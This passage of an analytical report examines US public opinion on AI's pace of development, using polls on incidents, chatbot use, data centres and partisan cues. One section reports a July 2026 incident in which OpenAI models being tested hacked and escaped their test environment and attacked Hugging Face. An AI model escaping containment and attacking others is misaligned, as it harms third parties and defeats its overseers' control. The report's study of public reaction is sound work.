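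All age groups moved by similar amounts, from 13 points among adults under 30 to 16 among those over 50, but then diverged. Among people aged 50 to 64, the 16-point rise had shrunk to 13 points after a year, 9 after two and 4 by June 2026. It therefore halved twice in 34 months, a half-life of 17 months assuming the whole effect eventually fades. At that rate, only about 10 points should have been left after the first year, not 13. A fading shock weakens fastest at first, but this decline began slowly and, if anything, sped up. Chance could explain some of the mismatch. These people may also have been slowly changing their minds for other reasons, rather than getting over a shock.

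Young adults' growing concern has kept this decline from showing in the national figure, which makes the shock of ChatGPT look permanent even though it was mostly temporary for at least one large group.

### The incidents of 2026

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models hacked the systems surrounding the test, escaped from them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and went to the police before it knew the source. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. The immediate damage was limited, but many observers called the incident a "warning shot", and some considered it the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared.

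A second burst of news came in September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning and several heads of AI companies then called for slower development (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). The heads of Meta and Nvidia disagreed, as did President Trump (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

If events like these move opinion quickly, polls should have changed between spring and autumn. Two pollsters asked the same question on both sides.

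- On pace, the "too quickly" shares that YouGov (2026) recorded in June (65%) and July (63%) fall on either side of the incident. The second poll began four days after OpenAI's disclosure.
- On harm, Quinnipiac University Poll found 55% in March expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. It found 53% in late September, after both the incident and the calls for a slowdown. The share expecting more good was 34% both times.

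Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, and both are in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. The September result is also evidence against Mazur, because people did not become more negative on this measure even though AI risk had been in the news for weeks and experts were disagreeing in public.

Other measures may have moved. YouGov polled Americans again on 18–21 September and headlined the results *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. It found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious. Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When it offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and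 47% wanted them to slow down. These figures are high, but without earlier answers to the same questions, nobody can tell how much the summer's events contributed.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI news. An event that frightened people directly should have moved both at least a little, so something other than the events themselves must explain the difference.

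The table compares these cases with the earlier ones. Only the nuclear rows measure support, so a fall in those rows is equivalent to a rise in the others.

| Event | Question | Before | Soon after | About a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | CBS News: approve of more nuclear plants | 69% (1977) | 46% | No comparable figure |
| Fukushima, 2011 | CBS News: approve of more nuclear plants | 57% (2008) | 43% | No comparable figure |
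| Fukushima, 2011 | Gallup: favour nuclear energy | 57% | No comparable figure | 57% |
| Uber crash, 2018 | AAA: afraid to ride in a self-driving car | 63% | 73% | 71% |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Pew: more concerned than excited | 38% | 52% (after 8 months) | 51% (after 20 months) |
| Hugging Face incident, 2026 | YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | 65% | 63% | Not yet known |
| Incident and slowdown debate, 2026 | Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 55% | 53% | Not yet known |

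The best test of how the July incident affected opinion may be a third round of the survey behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which would need to repeat the same questions. The survey uses a probability panel and had already asked its main AI questions twice. Its second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure.

### Why an alarming event can leave no trace

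The simplest reason is that many people never heard about the Hugging Face incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show how they felt about messages on AI risk. By late August, most participants still had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified when they were told about it, and people who had earlier dismissed catastrophic risk as fearmongering came to see it as plausible. The groups were small and not a random sample. Engagious also changed other parts of its script between rounds, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the incident. Still, the findings suggest that the incident could alarm people but hadn't reached them.

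When few people have heard of an event, its effect on national opinion is hard to detect, even if the event is persuasive. Suppose a quarter of Americans had heard of the incident by late July, and it changed the answer of one in ten of them. The national figure would rise by 2.5 points. YouGov would need a change of about five points to be confident that it wasn't chance.

The pace question also has little room to register growing concern. About two-thirds of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast, and someone who gave that answer in June couldn't give it more strongly in July. If an event turned their mild unease into real fear, the total would stay the same. This may be why answers to a question about how serious the risks are showed some change in September, while answers to a question about harm in daily life did not.

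The incident may have confirmed what some people already believed. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI likely before the incident, though few of them ranked AI among their main issues. Other people may have worried more about a different danger. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. An escape from a test environment is evidence about the second, less common concern. The incident was also remote from most people's lives, much as an earthquake in Japan seemed remote to the British.

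### What would make a shock last

Repeated incidents can turn temporary reactions into lasting concern. Suppose that each incident raises concern by 10 points and that the effect has a half-life of nine months. A year after a single incident, about 4 points remain. If a similar incident happens every year, the remaining effects add up until concern moves between about 7 points above the baseline just before each incident and 17 just after it. This calculation overstates the buildup, because people who have already changed their minds can't do so again, and a tenth incident would be less surprising than the first. But it shows why a series of moderate incidents could matter more than one dramatic failure. When Chernobyl happened, Americans had already heard about reactor meltdowns because of Three Mile Island.

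Accidents probably move opinion more when they have visible victims, though such victims aren't essential. The Uber crash killed one person on an ordinary street, and fear of self-driving cars then rose by more than any change YouGov or Quinnipiac recorded after the Hugging Face breach, where the victim was a company. Three Mile Island caused no known deaths, but pictures of families leaving their homes made it easy to imagine having to do the same. Nick Reese, a former American security official, told Huamani and Chan that people do not tolerate airline crashes but "do tolerate significant AI failures". One reason may be that so few AI failures have had visible victims.

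A policy response can prolong a shock, because hearings, inquiries and new laws bring the event back into the news and show people that officials took it seriously. The policy can also outlast the public opinion that produced it. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants by 2022. When the last ones shut in April 2023, slightly late, most Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought the closure was wrong. A brief period of alarm might therefore be enough to slow AI if a legislature acts during it. The example also suggests that poll forecasters can't rely on a strict law as evidence of lasting public demand.

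An organised movement matters because someone has to explain what an event means, and keep explaining it after news coverage ends. Antinuclear groups were ready to do this when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Groups that want AI regulated also exist, and the Engagious tests show that pro-regulation messages can be revised around a real event within weeks. In the first round, warnings from the heads of AI companies failed to persuade conservatives. Citing the incident worked better, at least during the sessions.

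So the summer of 2026 is weak evidence about what a worse accident would do. If a future accident injured identifiable people and most Americans heard about it, a rise of around ten points on the pace question would be in line with the earlier cases, although the high starting point might keep it smaller. A ten-point rise would take YouGov's 63% to a little over 70%. Most of the increase could remain ten months later, as it did after the Uber crash, or all of it could be gone within a year, as happened in the US after Fukushima.

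## Does using AI make people more willing to see it speed up?

About half of American adults now use a chatbot. According to the familiarity hypothesis, people come to support a technology as they become familiar with it through use. If this is true of AI, the majority who say it is developing too fast should shrink as use spreads. Using AI seems to make people somewhat friendlier to it, but the effect is probably too small to change national figures much. People also encounter AI through their jobs and through plans for data centres near their homes, where they have less reason to like it.

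Very few users want AI to go faster. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said too slowly. About a quarter used chatbots every day, so even if all of that 2% were daily users, roughly nine in ten daily users did not want more speed. About half of respondents used chatbots at all, but only 21% of respondents thought the pace was right or too slow, so more than half of users must have answered "too quickly" or "not sure". In an April poll, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 21% used AI tools at least daily but only 3% thought American companies were investing too little in AI, so most daily users did not think investment was too low.

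### Users see more benefit but not less danger

Surveys at a single point in time usually find that users like AI more than non-users do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center classed respondents as heavy users if they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and as light users if they had used it a few times at most. The first row of the table comes from its February–March survey and the others from June–July.

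| Answer | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| AI will be good for education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| AI will be bad for the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

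Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that heavy users expect far more good from AI in medicine and education than everyone else does, but are just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. Annenberg did not ask about pace, so views on regulation are the nearest substitute. Heavy users differed from everyone else on regulation by only 8 points, which chance could produce in groups of this size. Even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

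The differences that do exist may be due to selection, because people who already liked AI may have been more likely to start using it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026), which analyses an earlier Pew survey, notes that data of this kind can't separate selection from an effect of using AI. Non-users' reasons suggest that selection matters. Six in ten told Pew Research Center that lack of interest was a major reason for not using chatbots, and many cited worries about privacy and accuracy.

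Lasting traits may also influence what people think of AI, whatever their experience of it. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times and found that those with consistently higher political trust were more positive about AI. If trusting people are also quicker to try a chatbot, users will be more positive about AI than non-users even if using it changes nobody's mind.

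People who use AI more are usually more positive about it, but age groups show the reverse. In Annenberg's summer survey, 34% of people aged 65 and over had not used AI in the past month, compared with 15% of adults under 30. Yet only 30% of the older group expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 47% of the younger group. This suggests that use is not the main influence on opinion.

### What happened when researchers assigned people to use ChatGPT

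Researchers can avoid the selection problem by choosing at random who uses AI. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) did this in *Rage Against the Machine*, with 1,041 working-age British adults in July 2023. Each did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments, and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to, then asked everyone about AI.

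People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. This is the best evidence for the familiarity hypothesis, because the only systematic difference between the groups was the instruction to use ChatGPT.

But the researchers asked their questions at the end of a session of about half an hour, so the effect may have worn off by the following week. Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, which excluded the people most opposed to AI. Men who used ChatGPT became about 10 points more likely to say that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with about 1 point for women, although the study was too small to be sure of that difference.

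### What happened as use spread

Until the middle of 2025, opinion in the United States seemed to be moving as the hypothesis predicts. *More Americans Now Call AI ‘Exciting,’ ‘Useful,’ and ‘Futuristic’* (Ticong, 2025) describes a survey in which Jason Jeffrey Jones of Stony Brook University asked new respondents the same question about AI development every day for a year. Support grew among both Democrats and Republicans.

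That pattern had broken by 2026, when Americans told Gallup that they knew more about AI than in 2024 but were also more negative about it. Both changes appeared in every age group, and opinion worsened most among adults under 30, who are among the heaviest users. Familiarity grew both when opinion improved and when it worsened, so something else must have had more influence in at least one of those periods.

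European evidence is mixed too. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* used repeated surveys in the Netherlands and found that people quickly became aware of ChatGPT without becoming clearly more negative about its effect on society. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares Swiss surveys from before and after the arrival of tools like ChatGPT. Across seven possible uses of AI, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%. The Swiss questions covered decisions such as whom to hire or when to release a prisoner, in which somebody else uses AI and the person affected has little say, so enjoying a chatbot at home would not necessarily make people more willing to accept these uses.

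Few studies follow the same people over time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people for more than a year and found that they felt increasingly dependent on AI, while both their positive and negative attitudes towards it weakened. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because people may stop having strong feelings about a tool once it is part of their routine. That would make them less alarmed about AI without making them keen to speed it up.

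The experiment's results are compatible with the national trends. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years. Suppose the new users, 16% of adults, became 7 to 10 points less likely to want limits on AI, as in the experiment, and stayed that way. National support for limits would then fall by only 1.1 to 1.6 points. Most polls couldn't detect a change that small, and any bad news about jobs could easily cancel it out.

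### Contact through work

Someone who uses AI at work can see that it helps them and that it might also replace them. In Pew's February survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work tasks. Among all adults, three in ten thought chatbots made them more productive, while only 5% thought chatbots made them less productive. Yet most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and workers who become more productive may reasonably wonder whether their employer will need fewer of them.

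Using AI doesn't seem to reduce people's fear of losing work to it. Among people who work, Annenberg's February–March figures imply that about 46% of non-users, 39% of light users and 42% of heavy users were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. These differences are well within sampling error. In an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT didn't change people's fear of losing their own job on average, but it did increase their support for government-funded training, perhaps because they were thinking of other workers. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* cautions that the experiment took place before AI was common in workplaces, and that people may grow more afraid for their own jobs as companies use it more.

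Ford (2026) argues in *Substance or Spectacle*, a paper for the Phoenix Center think tank, that heavy use of AI already makes the danger feel more personal. He uses Pew data on about 5,100 workers. Those who expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general were more likely than others to expect one on themselves. The gap was about 41 percentage points among light users and 51 among heavy users. Ford calls these expectations "concern", but a major impact can also be good. The survey dates from December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so most of the use it measured must have been of older kinds of AI.

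The most direct evidence that fear of automation makes people want slower technology comes from an experiment in Spain. According to Haslberger and colleagues, it found that telling people about the risks of technological change raised support for slowing it down, but not for compensating the people it harms. They also cite a series of studies in which information about automation changed what people believed without changing the policies they wanted. So growing fear about jobs could increase support for slowing AI, but it may not.

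Fear for one's own job can't explain most of the current "too fast" majority. Only 8% of Americans aged 65 and over told Annenberg they were worried about losing work to AI, since most had retired, but this age group was the most likely to tell YouGov that AI was moving too fast. They may be worried about their children's jobs, or about something else. Expecting fewer jobs also doesn't reliably make people hostile to AI. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people who expected AI to reduce jobs held steady between 2023 and 2024, while the share who thought AI does more harm than good fell.

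Actual layoffs might affect opinion more than predictions of layoffs. In Axios' *Youth poll*, from July and August 2026, 27% of adults aged 18 to 34 believed they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Axios notes the true share is probably smaller, but opinion depends on what people believe happened. In the same poll, 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier. That figure includes people who were uncomfortable then and still are, so it is only weak evidence of acceptance.

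### Data centres

Attitudes to the large data centres needed to train and run AI models have changed faster than anything else measured in this section. In February and March 2026, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. By June and July, 61% opposed them and 14% supported them.

People did change their minds. Among the 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed both times, opposition rose by 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5. Their view of AI's overall impact on the country hardly changed, so they had not simply turned against AI. Opposition rose about as much among heavy users of AI (from 48% to 60%) as among non-users (from 53% to 64%). It grew in both parties, somewhat faster among Republicans.

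Many people had probably only just formed an opinion. In a December 2025 poll of registered voters by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, 36% favoured a local data centre, 32% opposed one and 32% were unsure (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025, *Views of AI and data centers*). Most respondents had heard little or nothing about the subject. Annenberg used a different sample and question, so the two polls don't show exactly how far opinion moved over the winter. Data centres now seem to be at least as unwelcome as nuclear reactors, which just over half of Americans would oppose in their area.

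People can oppose a local data centre without wanting AI to slow down. The voters in Navigator's poll worried most about energy use and higher bills. Navigator also tested two replies to the argument that America should build more data centres to create jobs and compete with China. Voters preferred building them while making technology companies pay their fair share to that argument by 44 points, but preferred slowing or stopping construction to it by only 4. Companies could therefore win over some opponents by paying more of the costs, at least if those preferences survived the change of mood in 2026. If companies don't win them over, local objections could slow AI development even where the objectors have no opinion about its pace.

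Most of these people are reacting to data centres they expect or have read about. Navigator found in December that few had heard of plans for one in their own community. Annenberg did not separate people who live near a data centre from everyone else, so its results don't show whether those neighbours have become used to it or grown angrier.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis offer a good test of direct experience, because a passenger can judge within minutes whether the car drives well. People who are afraid of the cars don't ride in them, so comparing passengers with everyone else would not be enough. A better test would survey the same city before and after a service starts, and compare the change with that in a similar city without one. If only passengers became more favourable, the likely reason would be the benefit of the ride. If their neighbours did too, seeing the cars drive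 safely might be enough.

National surveys can't separate these groups, but they suggest that familiarity has mixed effects. *Adopting AI* (2023) used American surveys from 2018 and 2020 to study support for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous technologies, and its subtitle says that familiarity breeds "both trust and contempt". The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI drives worse than people fell by seven percentage points between 2023 and 2026. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI drives about as well as a person, not better.

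Americans respect AI's driving more than they used to, but this hasn't made them friendlier to AI in general. About as many thought AI did more harm than good in 2026 as in 2023. Recognising that a machine can do a job well may even add to the fear that it will replace the person who does it now. A good ride in a driverless taxi also gives the passenger very little evidence about whether a company should train a more powerful model.

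### Which kind of contact is growing fastest

Voluntary use has probably grown fastest so far, but its growth may be slowing. About seven in ten Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year, while 21% thought it at least somewhat likely. If all of that 21% started, users would rise from 49% of adults to about 60%. Based on the experiment's figures, that increase would reduce support for limits on AI by about one point. In Annenberg's surveys, the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% in February–March to 16% in June–July. School holidays may explain part of the drop, but the share also fell among people over 65.

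People can encounter AI through work and data centres whether or not they want to. An employer can introduce AI over the objections of its staff, and a company can propose a data centre in a town where hardly anyone uses a chatbot. If these kinds of contact grow faster than voluntary use, as seems likely, familiarity will probably do little to reduce the majority who say AI is developing too fast, and could enlarge it.

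Even satisfied users have little personal reason to want faster development. Someone who relies on a chatbot would lose something if it disappeared, but they would keep it if development slowed.

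## Do people take their view from politicians, experts and company leaders?

Using a chatbot gives people little evidence about whether its makers should slow down, and few people have the time or training to look into the question themselves. Many people probably take their view from politicians, experts and company leaders. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump rejected the idea. If Americans mostly follow their party's leaders, wanting to slow AI should become a Democratic position. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say AI is developing too fast, but most Republicans say so too. The polls can't yet show whether the September disagreement widened the gap.

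### How leaders' messages turn into poll answers

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people don't have a finished opinion waiting for a pollster. They have a mixture of reasons pointing in different directions. His model has three steps:

- **Receive.** The more closely people follow politics, the more of their leaders' messages reach them.
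- **Accept.** People reject messages that conflict with their values or their party, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.
- **Sample.** When a pollster asks a question, people answer from whichever reasons come to mind.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose everyone starts with twelve reasons, eight suggesting that AI is moving too fast and four suggesting that it isn't. Each person answers by picking one reason at random, so 67% say "too fast". Leaders then send out ten messages. Attentive people receive eight and inattentive people receive two, and everyone accepts half of what they receive.

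If leaders of both parties want AI slowed, attentive people gain four more reasons to say "too fast". Of their 16 reasons, 12 now favor that answer, so 75% of them give it. Inattentive people gain one, which brings them to 9 out of 13, so 69% say "too fast". Both percentages are the same whichever party people support.

Now suppose Democratic leaders send ten messages in favour of slowing AI and Republican leaders send ten against. Attentive people recognise the other party's messages and reject them all. Attentive Democrats end up at 75% as before, but attentive Republicans gain four reasons against slowing AI and fall to 8 out of 16, or 50%. Inattentive people can't tell which party sent a message, so they accept one from each side and end up at 9 out of 14, or 64%, in both parties.

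| Share saying "too fast" | Leaders agree, either party | Leaders split, Democrats | Leaders split, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive people | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Inattentive people | 69% | 64% | 64% |
| Whole party, if half are attentive | 72% | 70% | 57% |

Attentive people in the two parties split first, and are 25 points apart while inattentive people don't differ at all. The example also shows that a large majority in either party can survive a split between leaders. Zaller's best-known evidence came from the Vietnam War, which attentive liberals and conservatives both supported while leaders agreed on it. They moved apart once leaders divided.

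Voters may agree with politicians because the politicians persuaded them, or because they chose candidates who already shared their views. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz separated these explanations with repeated surveys of the same people. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush wanted to let workers invest part of their Social Security contributions, and Al Gore opposed this. Voters who learned the candidates' positions during the campaign mostly adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred, rather than switching to the candidate they agreed with. Lenz found the same pattern on other issues, but voters did judge politicians on results, especially on the economy. So a Trump supporter who hears that Trump opposes slowing AI may come to oppose it too, but one who loses a job to AI may come to think less of Trump.

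### When people ignore their leaders

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how far party loyalty can override the content of a policy. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported in 2003 that students would support either a generous or a strict welfare policy if they believed their own party backed it. The political scientist John Bullock found in 2011 that when people read a fuller description of a policy, its content influenced them at least as much as the parties' positions did. Most poll questions on AI's pace describe no policy at all, so party positions could influence the answers more than they would influence opinion on a bill that named specific safety tests.

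Trump had at different times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope therefore told some respondents that he backed the liberal position and others that he backed the conservative one. Many Republicans followed him in either direction, and those who knew least about politics were among the most likely to. This can be consistent with Zaller's expectation that attentive people move first, because the experiment gave everyone the message. Outside an experiment, the people who would follow a president most readily may never hear what he said.

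People should also rely less on cues from politicians when they have personal experience of an issue. In 2026, for example, opposition to local data centres grew faster among Republicans than among Democrats, although a Republican president was promoting the industry that builds them. Voters can picture a data centre on the edge of town or a higher electricity bill. They have no comparable experience of an AI system escaping human control, so politicians probably have more influence on their views about that.

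### Climate change and nuclear power

Climate change is the usual warning of how opinion on a scientific issue can split once parties take sides. In the late 1990s, roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun, a gap of a few points. By 2008, as the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright showed, about three-quarters of Democrats said so but only about four in ten Republicans did, a gap of more than 30 points.

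In *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010 and studied what influenced it. Politicians' cues and the state of the economy had the largest effects. News coverage also had an effect, but the amount of coverage depended mostly on those same two factors. Extreme weather had no measurable effect, and the spread of scientific information had very little. The index has only 36 readings, which makes it hard to separate so many influences, and politicians may partly have been responding to their voters. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that experts' warnings alone would maintain public concern about AI.

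In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed more than two decades of American news coverage and found that Democratic politicians' messages on climate change were more common than Republican ones. Republican scepticism tended to grow after coverage of Democrats, which suggests that many Republicans were reacting against the other party's leaders rather than following their own. This fits the fact that John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, supported limits on carbon emissions. If Merkley and Stecula are right, Democratic leaders could cause a party split over AI by prominently supporting a slowdown, even if Republican leaders don't attack the idea.

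The split over nuclear power was smaller. De Kirby and Nordhaus argue that leaders began to divide in the 1960s between those who valued equality and distrusted large institutions and those more comfortable with hierarchy and private enterprise, and that the public then followed. The division was widest among educated and politically engaged people, as Zaller's model predicts. De Kirby and Nordhaus want egalitarian leaders to champion nuclear power, so they have some reason to emphasise leaders' influence. Protests and rising costs could also have moved leaders and the public at the same time.

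Between 2020 and 2025, support for building more nuclear power plants rose about equally among Republicans and Democrats, and the gap between them in Pew Research Center's surveys only went from 16 points to 17. This is a more hopeful precedent for AI than climate change, because it shows that a moderate partisan gap can last for years without growing into a broader partisan conflict.

### The slowdown calls and Trump's reply

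On 11 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said his company and its rivals must slow down. Amodei's plan, Huamani reports, would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to AI companies, with offices and company laptops. He asked democratic governments to help companies coordinate and to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's. He also wanted an exemption from competition law so that rival companies could work together on safety.

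Other company leaders agreed to varying degrees. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported "pacing", by which he meant progress that was still rapid but slower than it could have been. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that each company should make its own models safe, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said there was no need for new laws. The public therefore heard most of the leading AI developers broadly agree, while two of the industry's most famous leaders disagreed.

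On 13 September, Trump responded to calls for an AI slowdown by saying that America led China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but complained of "negative forces" bringing up things that he said would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*). Many people will have heard only part of this. The one-line summary of NPR's report, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026), mentioned the "negative forces" but not the guardrails.

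This is an imperfect test of Zaller's model. Trump had already declared that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", so some Republicans may have followed his lead long before September. The people calling for a slowdown were also not Democratic politicians. Musk had campaigned for Trump in 2024, and many voters would have struggled to say which party Amodei belongs to. Attentive Republicans therefore had a clear reason to side with Trump, but less reason than usual to see a slowdown as the Democratic position.

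### How divided the parties were before September

In its survey of February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled each of eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. People were also more likely to say the two would have done about the same on AI regulation (24%) than on any other issue. Annenberg's Matt Levendusky said the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do".

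A question that names Trump and Harris measures loyalty to them as much as views on AI, so this result doesn't show agreement about AI itself. Even the smallest gap was very large. In the same survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among people with jobs, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans were worried about losing work to AI. The parties already differed on AI in early 2026, though less than on most issues.

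Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) describes a June 2025 survey in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. In earlier surveys, going back to 2021, Republicans had been the more concerned party. By February 2026, Democrats had also become less confident than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, according to Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

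The obvious explanation is that Trump had replaced Biden as president. People tend to trust a government run by their own party and worry more under the other party. However, young adults, who lean Democratic, became much more wary of AI over the same period, so age may explain some of the shift better than party does. If the presidency is the main cause, the gap could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president, especially one who promoted AI.

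### Did September widen the gap on pace?

The table shows the share in each party who said AI was advancing or developing too fast. The YouGov figures come from its polls in early May, late May and July, and the September figures come from Labow.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
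| YouGov | 25–27 July | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The gap was almost twice as wide in the poll taken after Trump rejected a slowdown, but this doesn't establish a change, because the two pollsters' surveys differed in more than their dates. Only AP-NORC used a random sample, and its mention of the United States may have made Republicans in particular think of competition with China. Pollsters also differ on who counts as a party supporter. Annenberg, for example, includes independents who lean towards a party, whereas YouGov lists independents separately.

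Chance could also explain much of the difference. If each party made up about a third of each sample, the margin of error on the gap between the parties, after weighting, is roughly 8 points for YouGov's July poll and 7 for AP-NORC's. The margin on the difference between the two gaps is then about 10 points, about the same size as the difference itself.

The pattern also doesn't fit the explanation that Trump persuaded his supporters. The Republican figure was only 2 points lower in September than in July, while the Democratic figure was 8 points higher. If the gap really widened, most of the widening would come from Democrats reacting against Trump, much as Merkley and Stecula think Republicans reacted against Democrats on climate change.

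In YouGov's polls, the share of Republicans saying "too quickly" fell by 10 points between the start of June and late July, slightly more than sampling error would usually produce. But the fall came before the argument in September, and comparing three political groups across several polls can be expected to produce an odd result now and then.

A proper comparison needs the same question from the same pollster before and after mid-September. The 24-point gap in YouGov's poll of 18–21 September can't be added to the series because the question covers how serious AI's risks are, not the pace of development. The closest available comparison spans a much longer period. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about AI ending humanity in 2023, but by September 2026 YouGov found them 17 points apart, again because the left had moved. That gap opened at least as fast as the one between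 the parties over climate change, although liberals and conservatives are often further apart than the parties are.

### Many Republicans had not received the cue

A poll taken two days after Trump's reply helps explain why Republicans moved so little. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports that 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI, while only 18% put innovation first. Among Democrats, 80% put safety first. The online poll covered 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September.

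When asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. So most Republicans had not concluded that he favoured innovation. Some probably hadn't heard his remarks. Others may have assumed that he shared their own priorities, as people often do with politicians they like. In Lenz's account, voters adopt a leader's position after learning what it is, so Trump may still be able to move Republican opinion if he repeats his position often enough.

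Trump would start with weaker support on AI than he has overall, even among Republicans. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 42% had no opinion on it and 18% disapproved. At least 37% of Republicans therefore supported him in general but not on AI. Those with no opinion might follow him once they have heard more, or they might decide they dislike what they hear.

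### Which AI questions divide the parties

The gap between Democrats and Republicans varies widely with the question. In a May poll of voters by Fox News (2026), 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted regulation to put the public interest first. But about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. In June, Pew Research Center found that more Republicans than Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

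| What respondents said | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the public interest first | Fox News, May | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| Put safety ahead of innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Being the AI leader is important | Pew Research Center, June | 34% | 54% | 20 points |
| Coordinate with other countries | Fox News, May | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 points |
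| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September | 4% | 40% | 36 points |

The parties agree most about goals. They differ more on pace, foreign countries and the government's performance, and most when the question names Trump. Labow reports the same pattern within a single poll. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but they disagreed about the environment and competition with other countries.

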